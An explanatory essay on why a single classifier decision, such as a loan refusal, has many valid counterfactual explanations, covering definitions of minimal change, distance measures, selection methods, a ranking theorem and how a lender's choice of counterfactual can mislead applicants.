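# When one model decision has many valid counterfactual explanations

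## Why does one decision have many counterfactuals?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a case to one of a few classes based on a list of features, each with a value, such as an income of £30,000, two credit cards, and an age of 58. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications into approvals and refusals, and employers use them to sort job applications. The class a classifier assigns to a person is its decision about that person. Developers usually fit the sorting rule to records of past cases rather than writing it by hand. The resulting model can involve millions of interacting quantities, so even the people who built it cannot find the reason for a particular refusal by inspecting it.

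A counterfactual explanation states that if certain features of a case had had different values, and the rest had stayed the same, the model would have decided differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations without describing the model's inner workings. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Anyone who can run the model can check the explanation by entering the altered application and looking at the output. The altered application is the counterfactual, and the features that differ from the original are its change set. Wachter and colleagues hoped people would use these explanations to understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again.

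They also noted, directly after giving the example, that one decision can have several counterfactuals. Other counterfactuals that don't mention income may be just as true of the same refusal. This is easy to miss because a single sentence about income sounds like the whole explanation.

### What counts as a minimal change

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it a different decision from the original. Validity alone excludes very little. If £45,000 turns the refusal into an approval, then probably so does £50,000, or £45,000 with an irrelevant change of postcode. To exclude such unnecessary changes, people who build explanation methods look for a minimal change. They use "minimal" in at least three senses, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) formally defines each.

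A valid change set can be minimal in three senses. It is subset-minimal if removing one or more of its features always loses the flip. It is minimal in aCardinality sense if no other valid change set has fewer features, which is the strictest form of the preference for sparsity. The third sense depends on how far the values move, regardless of how many features change. If d measures the distance between two applications and x is the current application, the closest counterfactual is the valid x′ with the smallest d(x, x′).

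A valid change set with the fewest features is always subset-minimal, because if any feature could be dropped, the remaining set would be valid and smaller. A subset-minimal set does not always have the fewest features, though, and the closest counterfactual can change yet another set of features.

### A loan with three minimal answers

Take a lender whose model uses four yes/no features: a (higher income), b (lower debt), c (longer in the job) and g (age under 50). The model approves an application if

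(a and b) or (a and c) or g.

The applicant has none of the four features, and the model rejects her application. Each feature can only change from no to yes, so the set of features that change (the change set) determines the counterfactual. There are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 nonempty change sets to try.

| Features changed | Model approves | Model still refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One | {g} | {a}, {b}, {c} |
| Two | {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,g}, {b,g}, {c,g} | {b,c} |
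| Three | {a,b,c}, {a,b,g}, {a,c,g}, {b,c,g} | none |
| Four | {a,b,c,g} | none |

Eleven of the fifteen sets are valid, but most of them include at least one unnecessary feature. For example, {a,b,c} still works without c, and {b,g} works without b. Removing every set with an unnecessary feature leaves three. She would have got the loan with a higher income and lower debt ({a,b}), with a higher income and more years in her job ({a,c}), or by being under 50 ({g}).

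All three statements are true and none contains anything unnecessary, but an applicant who heard only one could not guess the others. She might work on the things in {a,b} and {a,c}. She can do nothing about {g}, though she may well want to complain about it.

Any of the three counterfactuals can be minimal for the same model and applicant, depending on how minimal is defined. If it means fewest features, {g} is minimal because it changes one feature and the others change two. If it means smallest distance, the answer depends on how much a switch between "no" and "yes" counts for each feature. When every switch counts 1, the distance is just the number of features changed, so {g} is still minimal. With values of 2 for income, 1 for debt, 2 for time in the job and 5 for age, {a,b} is closest at distance 3, followed by {a,c} at 4 and {g} at 5. If debt counts 3 instead of 1, because it is hard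 to change, {a,b} moves to 5 and {a,c} becomes the closest.

When the features are numbers, the closest counterfactual may not even be subset-minimal. Suppose another lender adds up income and savings, in thousands of pounds, and approves any total of 100 or more. An applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 30 is 10 short, and could qualify by raising either figure by 10. But the nearest approved point in straight-line distance raises both figures by 5. It is √50, or about 7.1, away, while changing one figure alone means a distance of 10. The closest counterfactual therefore changes two features when changing one would have been enough.

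A distance measure can also distinguish between counterfactuals that change the same feature. Amgoud and Cooper use a toy classifier that chooses the beach on a hot day, the mountains on a mild day, and the cinema on a freezing day. On a hot day, changing the temperature to either "mild" or "freezing" changes the decision. Both counterfactuals change only one feature, so counting changed features can't distinguish between them. If the distance measure treats mild as closer to hot than freezing is, it selects only "mild".

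### Where the multiplicity comes from

The most general reason is that a classifier divides the possible inputs into regions with different decisions, and there are usually many ways to cross the boundary from a refusal to an approval. For the lender who adds up income and savings, the boundary is a straight line, and an applicant who is 10 short can reach it by splitting the 10 between income and savings in any way, such as 10 and 0, 7 and 3, or 5 and 5. With more features, or a boundary that bends, the crossing points can be far apart and involve quite different features.

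Features can also substitute for one another, as they do in the four-feature example. Once income is higher, lower debt and a longer time in the job are interchangeable, and being under 50 can replace all three changes. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe the same pattern in the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections after personality tests led to a discrimination lawsuit. It may be true both that a higher test score would have got him hired and that more work experience would have. Dandl and Molnar give another example in the chapter on counterfactuals for Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Anna's model predicts that she can charge €900 a month for her flat. Fifteen more square metres would raise the prediction above €1,000, but she can also reach €1,000 by allowing pets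 and installing better-insulated windows.

Other features change the decision only when they change together, as income and debt do for the loan applicant. Huang and Grote consider a hiring model in which a candidate would have got an interview if they had been a white man, but being white or being a man would not have been enough alone. Testing one feature at a time would miss that counterfactual.

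Dandl and Molnar also work through a case using real credit records with nine features for 522 customers. Their model, a support vector machine (a standard kind of classifier), gives a 58-year-old unskilled woman a 24.2% probability of being a good credit risk. She wants to borrow 6,143 over 48 months to buy a car. They list ten sets of changes that would raise the probability above 50%. All ten shorten the loan by 20 to 25 months. Six also change her from unskilled to skilled, and some of these lower her age by a few years. Three change her sex to male and make her slightly younger. The remaining one changes both her sex and her skill level and lowers her age by thirty years.

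The ten rows are less varied than they look, however, because they use only five different change sets. Three of these add further changes to one of the other two, which are {job, duration} and {age, sex, duration}. The additions appear because Dandl and Molnar's method scores candidates on several goals at once, including likeness to customers in the data, and an extra change can make a candidate more like those customers. Still, a reader would learn very different things from the two basic sets. Dandl and Molnar read the changes of sex as a sign of gender bias in the model, which nobody could suspect from a counterfactual about her job and the length of the loan.

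The explanations people receive also vary with the choices of whoever does the explaining. Two engineers can agree on every fact about the loan model and still report different counterfactuals, {g} and {a,b}, because one minimizes the number of features changed and the other minimizes the distance from the original input. Huang and Grote doubt that "minimal change" has a sensible general definition, since similarity depends heavily on context. They conclude that a person who contests a decision should be free to rely on any valid counterfactual, minimal or not. That seems right for contesting, where a single improper feature may be enough to trigger a review, but it is less help to someone who wants to know which of eleven valid change sets to read first.

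Chance also affects which of the model's existing counterfactuals a search finds, because search methods rarely try every possible input. The crudest method, trial and error, changes values at random until the decision flips, so two runs can easily end at different counterfactuals. The ten rows above came from a genetic algorithm, which starts from randomly altered copies of the application, favours the better ones, recombines them in pairs, slightly mutates the offspring, and repeats this over many rounds. Wachter and colleagues instead minimise a formula that combines the distance from the original application with the distance from the desired output. Such a search may settle on a local optimum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and which one it finds can depend on where it starts.

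### The Rashomon effect

Computer scientists often call this multiplicity the Rashomon effect. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a samurai's death, a premise Kurosawa took from a 1922 story by Ryunosuke Akutagawa. The title later came to mean disagreement between observers in general. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) lists uses of the term in ethnography, memory research and work on unreliable eyewitnesses. Following a 2015 book by Davis, Anderson and Walls, it defines the effect as a difference of perspective combined with equally plausible accounts, with no evidence to favor one over the others.

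The statistician Leo Breiman gave the phrase "Rashomon effect" its meaning in machine learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, used it to describe how many different equations often fit the same data with about the same error. Suppose a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best regression that uses five. There are about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and many of them generally come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gave three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He had also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions, all about equally accurate on test data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, still uses the term in Breiman's sense.

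Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (now in its third edition, Leanpub, last updated on 13 March 2025) extended the term "Rashomon effect" to counterfactuals. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* used it this way in January 2021, and *One Explanation to Rule them All* (2022) cites Molnar's 2019 edition as the source of the term. Hasan and Talbert use it in the same sense in *Mitigating the Rashomon Effect in Counterfactual Explanation* (2022). They cite the 2019 edition on another point, but their description of the film *Rashomon* matches the one in Dandl and Molnar's chapter almost word for word. To mitigate the effect, they propose a two-player game that narrows a pool of counterfactuals to a few good ones.

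Rashomon is a less apt comparison for counterfactuals than the popularity of the name suggests. Kurosawa's witnesses contradict one another, so they cannot all be right. Dandl and Molnar say that counterfactuals contradict one another too, since one may recommend changing feature A while another leaves A alone and changes B. Nobody can follow both recommendations to the letter, but they are compatible as statements about the model. All three of the loan applicant's counterfactuals are true of the model at once.

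### One model or several

The name now covers both many models of nearly equal accuracy and many counterfactuals for one outcome, so the two are easy to confuse. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) mentions both in a single appendix. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci distinguish them in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*. They point out that the usual methods look for the smallest change that flips the prediction of one fixed model, whereas a prediction problem often has several classifiers that perform almost equally well.

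In the loan example, suppose the lender's records contain hardly anyone who is 50 or over, with a higher income, a long time in the job and heavy debt. A second model that approves on (a and b) or g would then score about as well as the first, because the two disagree only about such people. But {a,c} is valid under the first model and not the second, so if the lender switched models while the applicant was raising her income and staying in her job, she would be refused again. *ElliCE* (2026) addresses this risk by looking for recourse, meaning a change that the affected person could carry out, that remains valid across the whole set of nearly equally accurate models.

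That kind of disagreement about a past decision ends once the lender says which model it ran, but the decision still has many counterfactuals. Even if the lender published the formula and double-checked the applicant's data, {a,b}, {a,c} and {g} would all remain valid, and none would contain an unnecessary change. The formula doesn't rank them, so a ranking has to come from somewhere else. Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, observe that researchers who don't ignore the problem commonly set up the search so that it can return only one answer.

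## How is a single counterfactual chosen?

The best-known search of this kind comes from Wachter and colleagues, who turned the choice into a minimisation problem. They look for the altered application x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

As before, x is the actual application and d(x, x′) is its distance from the altered application x′. The model f gives every application a numerical score, and y′ is the score the applicant would have needed. The squared term measures the gap between the altered application's score and that target, and λ sets how much missing the target counts relative to the size of the change. Maximising over λ makes the penalty for missing the target unlimited, so the chosen counterfactual is the x′ closest to x that reaches the target score.

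Developers can find a counterfactual with the tools they already use to train models, because the two problems are similar. They hold the model's internal weights fixed and adjust the case, whereas in training they hold the past cases fixed and adjust the weights until the outputs fit.

The program can't set λ to infinity, so it raises λ in steps. Suppose an applicant's score is 10 points short and each extra £1,000 of income adds one point. If the distance is s, the rise in income in thousands of pounds, the formula becomes λ(s − 10)² + s, which is smallest at s = 10 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.1 the answer is a rise of £5,000, halfway to the target. With λ = 1 it is £9,500, and with λ = 10 it is £9,950. The search stops once the score is close enough to the target. Hasan and Talbert describe a variant in which the developer fixes that tolerance instead of choosing λ. To avoid getting stuck at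 a poor local optimum, Wachter and colleagues run the search several times from random starting values and keep the best result.

### Dividing each feature by its spread

A distance between loan applications has to add pounds to years somehow. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature varies among the people in the data, then add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

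MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of people's values from the median value. If five customers have incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000. The distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £60,000, so the MAD is £10,000 and a rise of £15,000 counts as 1.5. If time in the job has a MAD of one year, three more years count as 3, twice as much as the rise in income. If the richest customer earned £900,000, the MAD would still be £10,000, but the standard deviation, the more usual measure of spread, would rise sharply. The formula fails for a yes/no feature if most people have the same value, because the MAD is then zero and the program cannot divide by it.

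Adding up absolute changes also tends to keep the number of changed features low. Recall the lender who adds income and savings, and the applicant who is 10 short. In straight-line distance, the nearest approved point raised both by 5. Now suppose that each thousand pounds of income costs 0.1 and each thousand of savings costs 0.2. Finding all 10 from income costs 1, an even split costs 1.5, and finding it all from savings costs 2. Every pound shifted from savings to income lowers the total, so the cheapest counterfactual changes income alone. (If the two costs were equal, every split would tie.)

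Wachter and colleagues tested how much the distance measure matters on the records of American law students. A small neural network predicted each student's first-year grade from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the law school entrance exam, the LSAT. They then searched for the change that would bring the prediction to the overall average. One student with a below-average prediction got these answers:

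| Distance measure | Grade-point average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| (Actual values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The model, the student and the target are the same in every row. The unscaled measure produces a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale, because it treats a change of one grade point as equal to a change of one exam point, although grade averages vary far less. Once Wachter and colleagues had stopped the search from using meaningless values for race, such as 0.3, the counterfactuals for both students recorded as black changed their race to white under every measure.

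They recommended the MAD distance only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for the subject and the task. Researchers have since used many other distances. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists more than half a dozen and notes that the choice of distance significantly affects the results.

### Sparsity, plausibility and feasibility

Artelt and colleagues point out that the definition of the closest counterfactual leaves out other things people want from an explanation. Sparsity is the simplest of these to add, since a program only has to count the changed features. The usual argument for sparsity is that people find short explanations easier to understand.

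Plausibility means that the altered case resembles real ones. Its importance is clearest with images, where a change too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's decision. The altered image is extremely close to the original but useless as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues concluded that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, measure plausibility by the average distance from the altered case to its nearest neighbours in the data. They also count how many of those neighbours get the new decision from the model, which they call discriminative power. A counterfactual surrounded by approvals is usually further from the original case than the closest one, which is just across the decision boundary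 and likely to have a mixture of approvals and refusals around it.

A counterfactual is feasible if the person could make the change. A crude filter for this rejects changes to race, or changes that would make someone younger. It would remove {g}, being under 50, from the loan applicant's three options. Amgoud and Cooper note that such a filter can leave a program with no answer, as it would when being younger is the only change that would help an applicant.

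A filter still treats all permitted changes alike, although people prefer some to others. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 crowd-workers a series of refused loan applications, each with two ways of getting approval, and asked which they would rather accept. They chose the closer option in about 63% of cases and the one with fewer changes in about 69%. These figures come from pairs deliberately chosen so that ordinary distance disagreed with a distance weighted by the researchers' own estimates of how hard each feature is to change. The weighted distance predicted participants' choices less accurately than chance. One participant ranked credit score as the second-easiest of five features to change, and another ranked it hardest. In a second study with 41 people, a model that learned each person's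 own weights, and the largest change that person would accept, predicted their choices correctly 84% of the time. So a distance measure can fit people's preferences reasonably well, but it probably needs to differ from person to person.

### How the scale decides the winner

The loan applicant from the first section can get approval through {a,b} (higher income, lower debt), {a,c} (higher income, longer in the job) or {g} (under 50). Suppose the changes have a weight of 2 for a, 1 each for b and c, and 4 for g. Then {a,b} and {a,c} tie for the lowest total at 3, while {g} totals 4. If g has a weight of 2 instead, {g} has the lowest total.

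The choice of comparison group alone can produce a gap like that between 4 and 2. Suppose she is 57, so she would have to be eight years younger. If the MAD of age among the lender's customers is two years, the scaled change is 8/2 = 4. If the lender calculates the spread from a more mixed group, with a MAD of four years, it is 8/4 = 2. The applicant and the model are the same, but the explanation now cites her age instead of her income. Selecting by sparsity would give {g} in either case.

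*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five candidate counterfactuals. The applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual changes her sex to male and her income to €28,000. Another gives her a permanent job, an income of €26,000 and an age of 31. The first is sparser because it changes two features rather than three. Hinns and colleagues then rescale income and age so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the applicant and the candidates, count a change of sex or job type as 1, and measure the straight-line distance from the applicant to each candidate. By this measure, the second counterfactual is closer, at a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first.

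That result is fragile because distances are scaled by the range of values among the candidates, so removing even the lowest-ranked ones can change which comes first. The two lowest-ranked candidates are both 35 years old. Without them, the ages run only from 30 to 32, so being a year older counts as 0.5 instead of 0.2. The distance to the permanent job rises to about 1.12, and the change of sex ranks first again.

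Scaling also doesn't settle ties, such as the one between {a,b} and {a,c} at 3. Hinns and colleagues point out that a method that must return one answer needs another rule to break ties, that any such rule is arbitrary, and that frequent ties are a sign that the ranking is too coarse. A simple rule is to keep whichever candidate the program finds first. If the program checks features in the order of the lender's spreadsheet, it will tell the applicant about her debt if the debt column comes before the time-in-job column, and about her time in the job otherwise. Some programs return the first flip they find without comparing it with other candidates. Such a program might tell her that she needed lower debt and to be under 50, even though being under 50 would have been enough.

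### Every such method amounts to a ranking

It is tempting to look for a method that avoids these choices and simply reports what is true of the model. Amgoud and Cooper proved that a wide class of methods cannot avoid them. They consider features with finitely many possible values, and explainers, meaning procedures that take a model and a case and return one or more sets of feature values. Suppose an explainer meets three conditions:

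- it always returns at least one answer;
- its answers contain only new values, different from the ones the person has now;
- putting those values into the case does flip the decision.

Under their theorem, an explainer meets all three conditions if and only if, for every model and case, it returns the top answer in some "faithful" ranking of the possible answers. A ranking is faithful if it places every set of new values that flips the decision above everything that does not. The theorem covers only one of the five types of counterfactual that Amgoud and Cooper distinguish, but nearly all existing programs produce that type.

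The proof has two directions. First, the model gives each possible decision to at least one case, so some change always flips the decision. The top of any faithful ranking must therefore consist of valid answers made of new values. Second, given an explainer that meets the conditions, we can rank the answers for each case by putting exactly those the explainer returns at the top, the remaining valid answers below them, and everything else at the bottom. This ranking is faithful.

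A lender that reports only {a,b} therefore can't say that the model chose this explanation, because some order of preference ranked {a,b} first, whether or not anyone set that order deliberately.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because the proof derives the ranking from the explainer's behaviour separately for each case. The ranking therefore need not be sensible, or even consistent from one applicant to the next. An explainer that reported {g} to people with an even number of credit cards and {a,b} to everyone else would satisfy the theorem. The ranking may also contain ties. An explainer that returned every valid answer would have all of them tied at the top, so there is a real preference only when the explainer leaves something out. Amgoud and Cooper work out the rankings behind several familiar methods, including subset-minimality, which keeps all three of the loan applicant's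 sets at the top, and counting features, which keeps only {g}.

There can still be reasons to prefer one ranking over another. The theorem requires valid answers at the top but doesn't specify their order, so arguments for an order must rest on other grounds. For example, a grade-point average of 8.4 is a bad answer by almost any standard, and an applicant who wants a loan next year has good reason to want {g} at the bottom.

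Even a developer with a well-argued ranking may be unable to find its top counterfactual. Checking that a counterfactual flips the decision takes only one run of the model. But Amgoud and Cooper show that, for a model written as a logical formula, checking that a counterfactual changes the fewest features, or is the closest, is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Developers therefore often settle for an approximate search. By the theorem, the output of such a search (with its random choices fixed) is still the top of some ranking, but that may not be the ranking in the program's documentation.

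### Attempts at a principled choice

Some researchers have tried to make the order of preference explicit and defend it. Hasan and Talbert use a two-player game to narrow a pool of counterfactuals, which they judge by four criteria: how hard a feature is to change, how large the change is, how unwilling the person is to make it, and how long it would take. They rate difficulty and unwillingness from 1 to 10, reserving a difficulty of 10 for features like race. The leader draws a counterfactual at random from the pool, and the follower sees it and draws another. The follower's counterfactual is shortlisted if the two choices are in equilibrium, meaning neither player would gain by switching, or if the players' payoffs differ by less than a set threshold. The players then draw again.

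Hasan and Talbert tested the game on 400 loan cases from the company LendingClub, using it to reduce up to ten counterfactuals per case to at most four. They picked one good counterfactual per case by hand and measured how well the game's selection matched it. The match was best when the game returned a single counterfactual and worst when they skipped the game and used the whole pool. But they had picked the reference answers by the same practical criteria that go into the payoffs, so the test mostly shows that the game reproduces their own ranking. The draws are random, and the four costs seem to largely determine the selection. Hasan and Talbert call the results preliminary.

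Stępka and colleagues pool the output of nine existing programs and then narrow it down without asking anyone for ratings. In their worked example, the model predicts whether a 24-year-old self-employed man earns more than $50,000 a year, and the nine programs produce 82 counterfactuals. They discard five that don't flip the prediction and another 18 that change his race, sex or native country, which leaves 59. Next they remove every counterfactual for which another is at least as good on closeness, plausibility and discriminative power, and better on at least one of them. The 13 that remain are called the Pareto front.

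Given the criteria, removing beaten candidates is hard to object to, but it rarely leaves a single answer. In the loan example, the criteria could be cost and number of changed features. If g has a cost of 2, {g} beats the other two sets because it has a lower cost and changes fewer features. If g has a cost of 4, {g} still changes fewer features but has a higher cost than the other two, so all three remain.

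Stępka and colleagues imagine an ideal counterfactual that has the best score found on every criterion, then choose the real candidate nearest to it. For the 24-year-old, that candidate changes only his capital gains, from $0 to $17,327. Few people could act on this, but it passed the feasibility filter, which protected only race, sex and native country. In the loan example with the cost of g set to 4, the method does not single one out. After both criteria are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, {a,b} and {a,c} have the best cost and the worst length, {g} has the reverse, and all three are equally far from the ideal.

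Stępka and colleagues describe this as a method that needs no information about the user's preferences. Users don't have to state any, but the choice of distance still builds preferences into the method. If the distance to the ideal is the sum of the differences, the method is the same as adding up the three scores with equal weights. Two other distances they tried select different counterfactuals. Leaving sparsity out of the criteria also leads to counterfactuals that change more features. On a set of German credit records, the chosen counterfactuals changed between 4.4 and 6.1 features on average, depending on the distance, compared with 1.9 for one of the nine programs on its own.

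They also simulated users who give the three criteria different weights. On the income data, their method gave the best result for about 85% of the weightings, losing mainly when one criterion had nearly all the weight. This is decent evidence that the method finds a compromise among the criteria, but not that 85% of people would be satisfied, since nobody knows how real people would weight these criteria or whether they care about them at all. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) describes a similar procedure for explaining the behaviour of smart homes. It first discards changes the user can't control, then scores the remaining candidates on four criteria and presents the one with the highest score.

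Jerzy Stefanowski, who helped develop the pooling method, writes in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) that beyond checking validity, there are no clear guidelines for relying on any single measure of a counterfactual's quality. Many of the measures conflict, and researchers who introduce a new method generally show that it does better on selected ones. Even very similar methods can produce counterfactuals that change quite different features, and no method has come out best overall. He still recommends the ideal-point method when many candidates remain after the comparison, but when only a few do, he suggests that the user could look at all of them.

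## How can a true counterfactual mislead?

Suppose the lender's ranking puts {a,b} first, so the lender tells the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income and lower debt. This is true, but she asked why the lender refused her, and people who ask why usually expect to hear the reason, or at least the main one. The lender doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan if she had been under 50, or if she had had a higher income and more time in her job.

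### Three false conclusions

She might conclude that her income and debt were the only reason for the refusal. But the model would have approved someone under 50 with the same income and debt, so the refusal depended on her age too. This mistake matters most to people who might have grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job either with one more year of experience or if he were white. If he hears only about the experience, he has no reason to suspect discrimination. Hearing a few more counterfactuals may not help. Dandl and Molnar list ten for the woman who wanted a car loan, and the first three change only her job and the length of the loan. A bank that reported only those three would hide the ones that change her sex.

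A more careful applicant might accept that there were other reasons but assume that she had heard the most important one. Importance has no agreed measure, but a common choice is the Shapley value, from game theory. To calculate it here, we make the four changes one at a time, in each of the 24 possible orders, and credit whichever change flips the decision. Being under 50 gets the credit in 14 orders, higher income in 6, and lower debt and a longer time in the job in 2 each. By this measure, her age mattered more than her income and debt combined. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, calculate Shapley values for decisions in the same way, although they doubt that such importance weights explain decisions well. Yet {a,b} can still be the closest counterfactual, as it was under one of the earlier sets of weights. So a lender can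 report the closest counterfactual in good faith and leave out the feature with the highest Shapley value.

She might also take the lender's answer as the only way to get a loan. Then she would start paying off her debt, although with a higher income she could stay in her job for longer instead. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a borrower who could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the borrower would do better to wait, but can see that only if told about both options.

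Features that the lender doesn't mention can also make the advice fail. In another example from Barocas and colleagues, a woman learns that she needs a higher income and less debt, so she moves to a better-paid job. The lender refuses her again, because the model also uses length of employment and hers has dropped to zero. The original explanation was still true, since it applied only if everything else stayed the same, but she had no way of knowing which other features the model used.

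Careful wording would prevent some of this confusion. If the lender said that a higher income and lower debt were "one of several changes that would have been enough", the applicant would know that there were other reasons and other ways to qualify. She still wouldn't know what they were, and she might well assume the lender had picked the most important.

### Do the counterfactuals conflict?

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) go further in *Explanation Hacking*, where they cite Molnar's book and write that different counterfactuals for the same decision give "conflicting and mutually exclusive reasons". Taken literally, this is wrong. {a,b} leaves her age unchanged and {g} changes only her age, so no single application could match both, but both counterfactuals are true of the model. This is why the comparison with *Rashomon* fits badly.

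Elsewhere in the chapter, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept this. They consider the objection that no counterfactual can be "the reason" when others are also true, and reply that there can be many true reasons, only some of which are "core" reasons. Their reply is about which reasons matter most, and it doesn't require any of them to conflict.

Two valid counterfactual explanations of the same decision contradict each other if each is taken as the only reason for it. For example, "the reason was your income and debt" and "the reason was your age" cannot both be the full explanation. The applicant may well read a single counterfactual this way, since she asked for a reason and got one answer.

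Counterfactuals can also conflict as advice. For example, the applicant may be unable to both raise her income and stay longer in her job, if the only way to earn more soon is to leave it. Usually, though, a person who follows two pieces of advice at once only wastes some effort. If the applicant manages to raise her income, pay off debt and stay longer in her job, the model approves her.

With some models, following both pieces of advice even undoes the benefit of following one. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a formula with this property, though they use it to make a different point. A system has three yes/no features, each with a current value of 1, and calculates the score

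A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃

The model makes one decision if the score is at least 1 and the other if it is lower. The current score is 1 + 1 − 2 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 1. Changing either A₁ or A₃ alone to 0 lowers the score to 0 and flips the decision. But if both are changed to 0, only the second term is left, so the score returns to 1 and the decision is the same as before.

Two changes that would each get a real loan approved could fail when made together. Barocas and colleagues suggest that a model might count extra debt against people with low incomes and in favour of people with higher ones. Such a model could refuse someone with a low income and a large debt, approve them with either a higher income or a smaller debt, and refuse them again with both. Advice about a single change can mislead too. Barocas and colleagues also imagine a model that favours people who have spent two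 to four years in their job over those who have stayed five or more. An applicant who is told that three years would have been enough, and waits for five to be safe, would be refused again.

Even in these cases the counterfactuals are all true, because each describes what would happen if nothing else changed. The conflict is between the plans people might base on them.

### Retirement, debt and a fire

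Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's better argument doesn't depend on any conflict. They describe a 65-year-old whose bank refuses a loan based on a model's output. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Both counterfactuals are true. They ask us to assume that age weighed most in the decision, and that the age counterfactual was also the closest to the decision boundary.

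The age counterfactual explains the refusal but offers no recourse, since nobody can become younger. The debt counterfactual offers recourse, but Sullivan and Kasirzadeh find something "epistemically suspicious" about it because it hides the feature that mattered most. They prefer to call it a recommendation rather than an explanation. They conclude that an explanation people can act on is not always the best one to give, and that the bank should always give the main reason too.

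The example assumes that the closest counterfactual changes the most influential feature. That isn't always true in our loan example, where age has the largest Shapley value but {a,b} can be closest. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh acknowledge in a footnote that there is no single objective way to measure closeness, and they leave open how to identify the core reasons. The argument still holds without the assumption about closeness, because a 65-year-old who hears only about debt has missed something important as long as age was important on any reasonable measure.

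Hearing only about age would also be misleading, because the 65-year-old would probably give up on the loan without learning that paying off debt and earning more could have secured it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh do not object to giving both counterfactuals when the two differ. Labelling the debt counterfactual as a recommendation would help stop people from mistaking it for the main reason, but they could still mistake it for the only way to get the loan.

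A second example concerns who is responsible for a bad outcome. A fire spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials that broke safety regulations, and the tenants ask why it spread so fast. It may be true that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls, and they could do this in their next flat. But this would be an absurd answer from the landlord, because it treats the fire as the tenants' problem when the developer was at fault. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think a bank does something similar when it follows a refusal with advice about debt. Barocas and colleagues had earlier raised the related worry that looking for the features easiest to change might hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race, and might lead people to believe they controlled the outcome.

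We find the landlord's answer absurd because we already know about the illegal materials. A loan applicant usually doesn't know whether the model treats age unfairly, and the explanation may be her only evidence. That makes a misleading choice of counterfactual harder to spot than in the fire example. But the comparison holds only if the bank has done something wrong. If the bank has a good and lawful reason to consider age, advice about debt doesn't shift any blame.

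Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that even a fair and robust model can deflect responsibility when the deeper causes are social. They mention COMPAS, a system that scores people who have been arrested on their risk of being arrested again. The causes of a high score probably include how police patrol certain neighbourhoods. This criticism is reasonable, but it applies to any explanation that mentions only facts about the individual, so choosing {g} over {a,b} would not answer it.

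### Explanation hacking

A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so whoever explains the decision has to filter them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh worry about "explanation hacking", in which explainers adjust the filter until it produces an answer they like. A company could look for advice that hides a bias, or give the applicant one counterfactual and someone else another. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Many researchers recommend tailoring explanations to recipients' interests, which can also become a search for welcome answers.

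The name comes from p-hacking in statistics. Researchers often treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A researcher can get past this threshold by collecting data until the result looks good, or by trying different variables. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they publish only a test that passed, readers will believe in an effect that isn't there.

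Choosing which valid counterfactual to show resembles p-hacking. In both, someone has many candidates and flexible rules for choosing among them, makes the choice after seeing the results, and shows the audience only the chosen one. But a p-hacked finding is more likely to be false the more tests the researcher ran, while a valid counterfactual is true however long the lender spent looking for it. The lender can still mislead by leaving out the other counterfactuals, much as an estate agent can by photographing only the rooms without damp.

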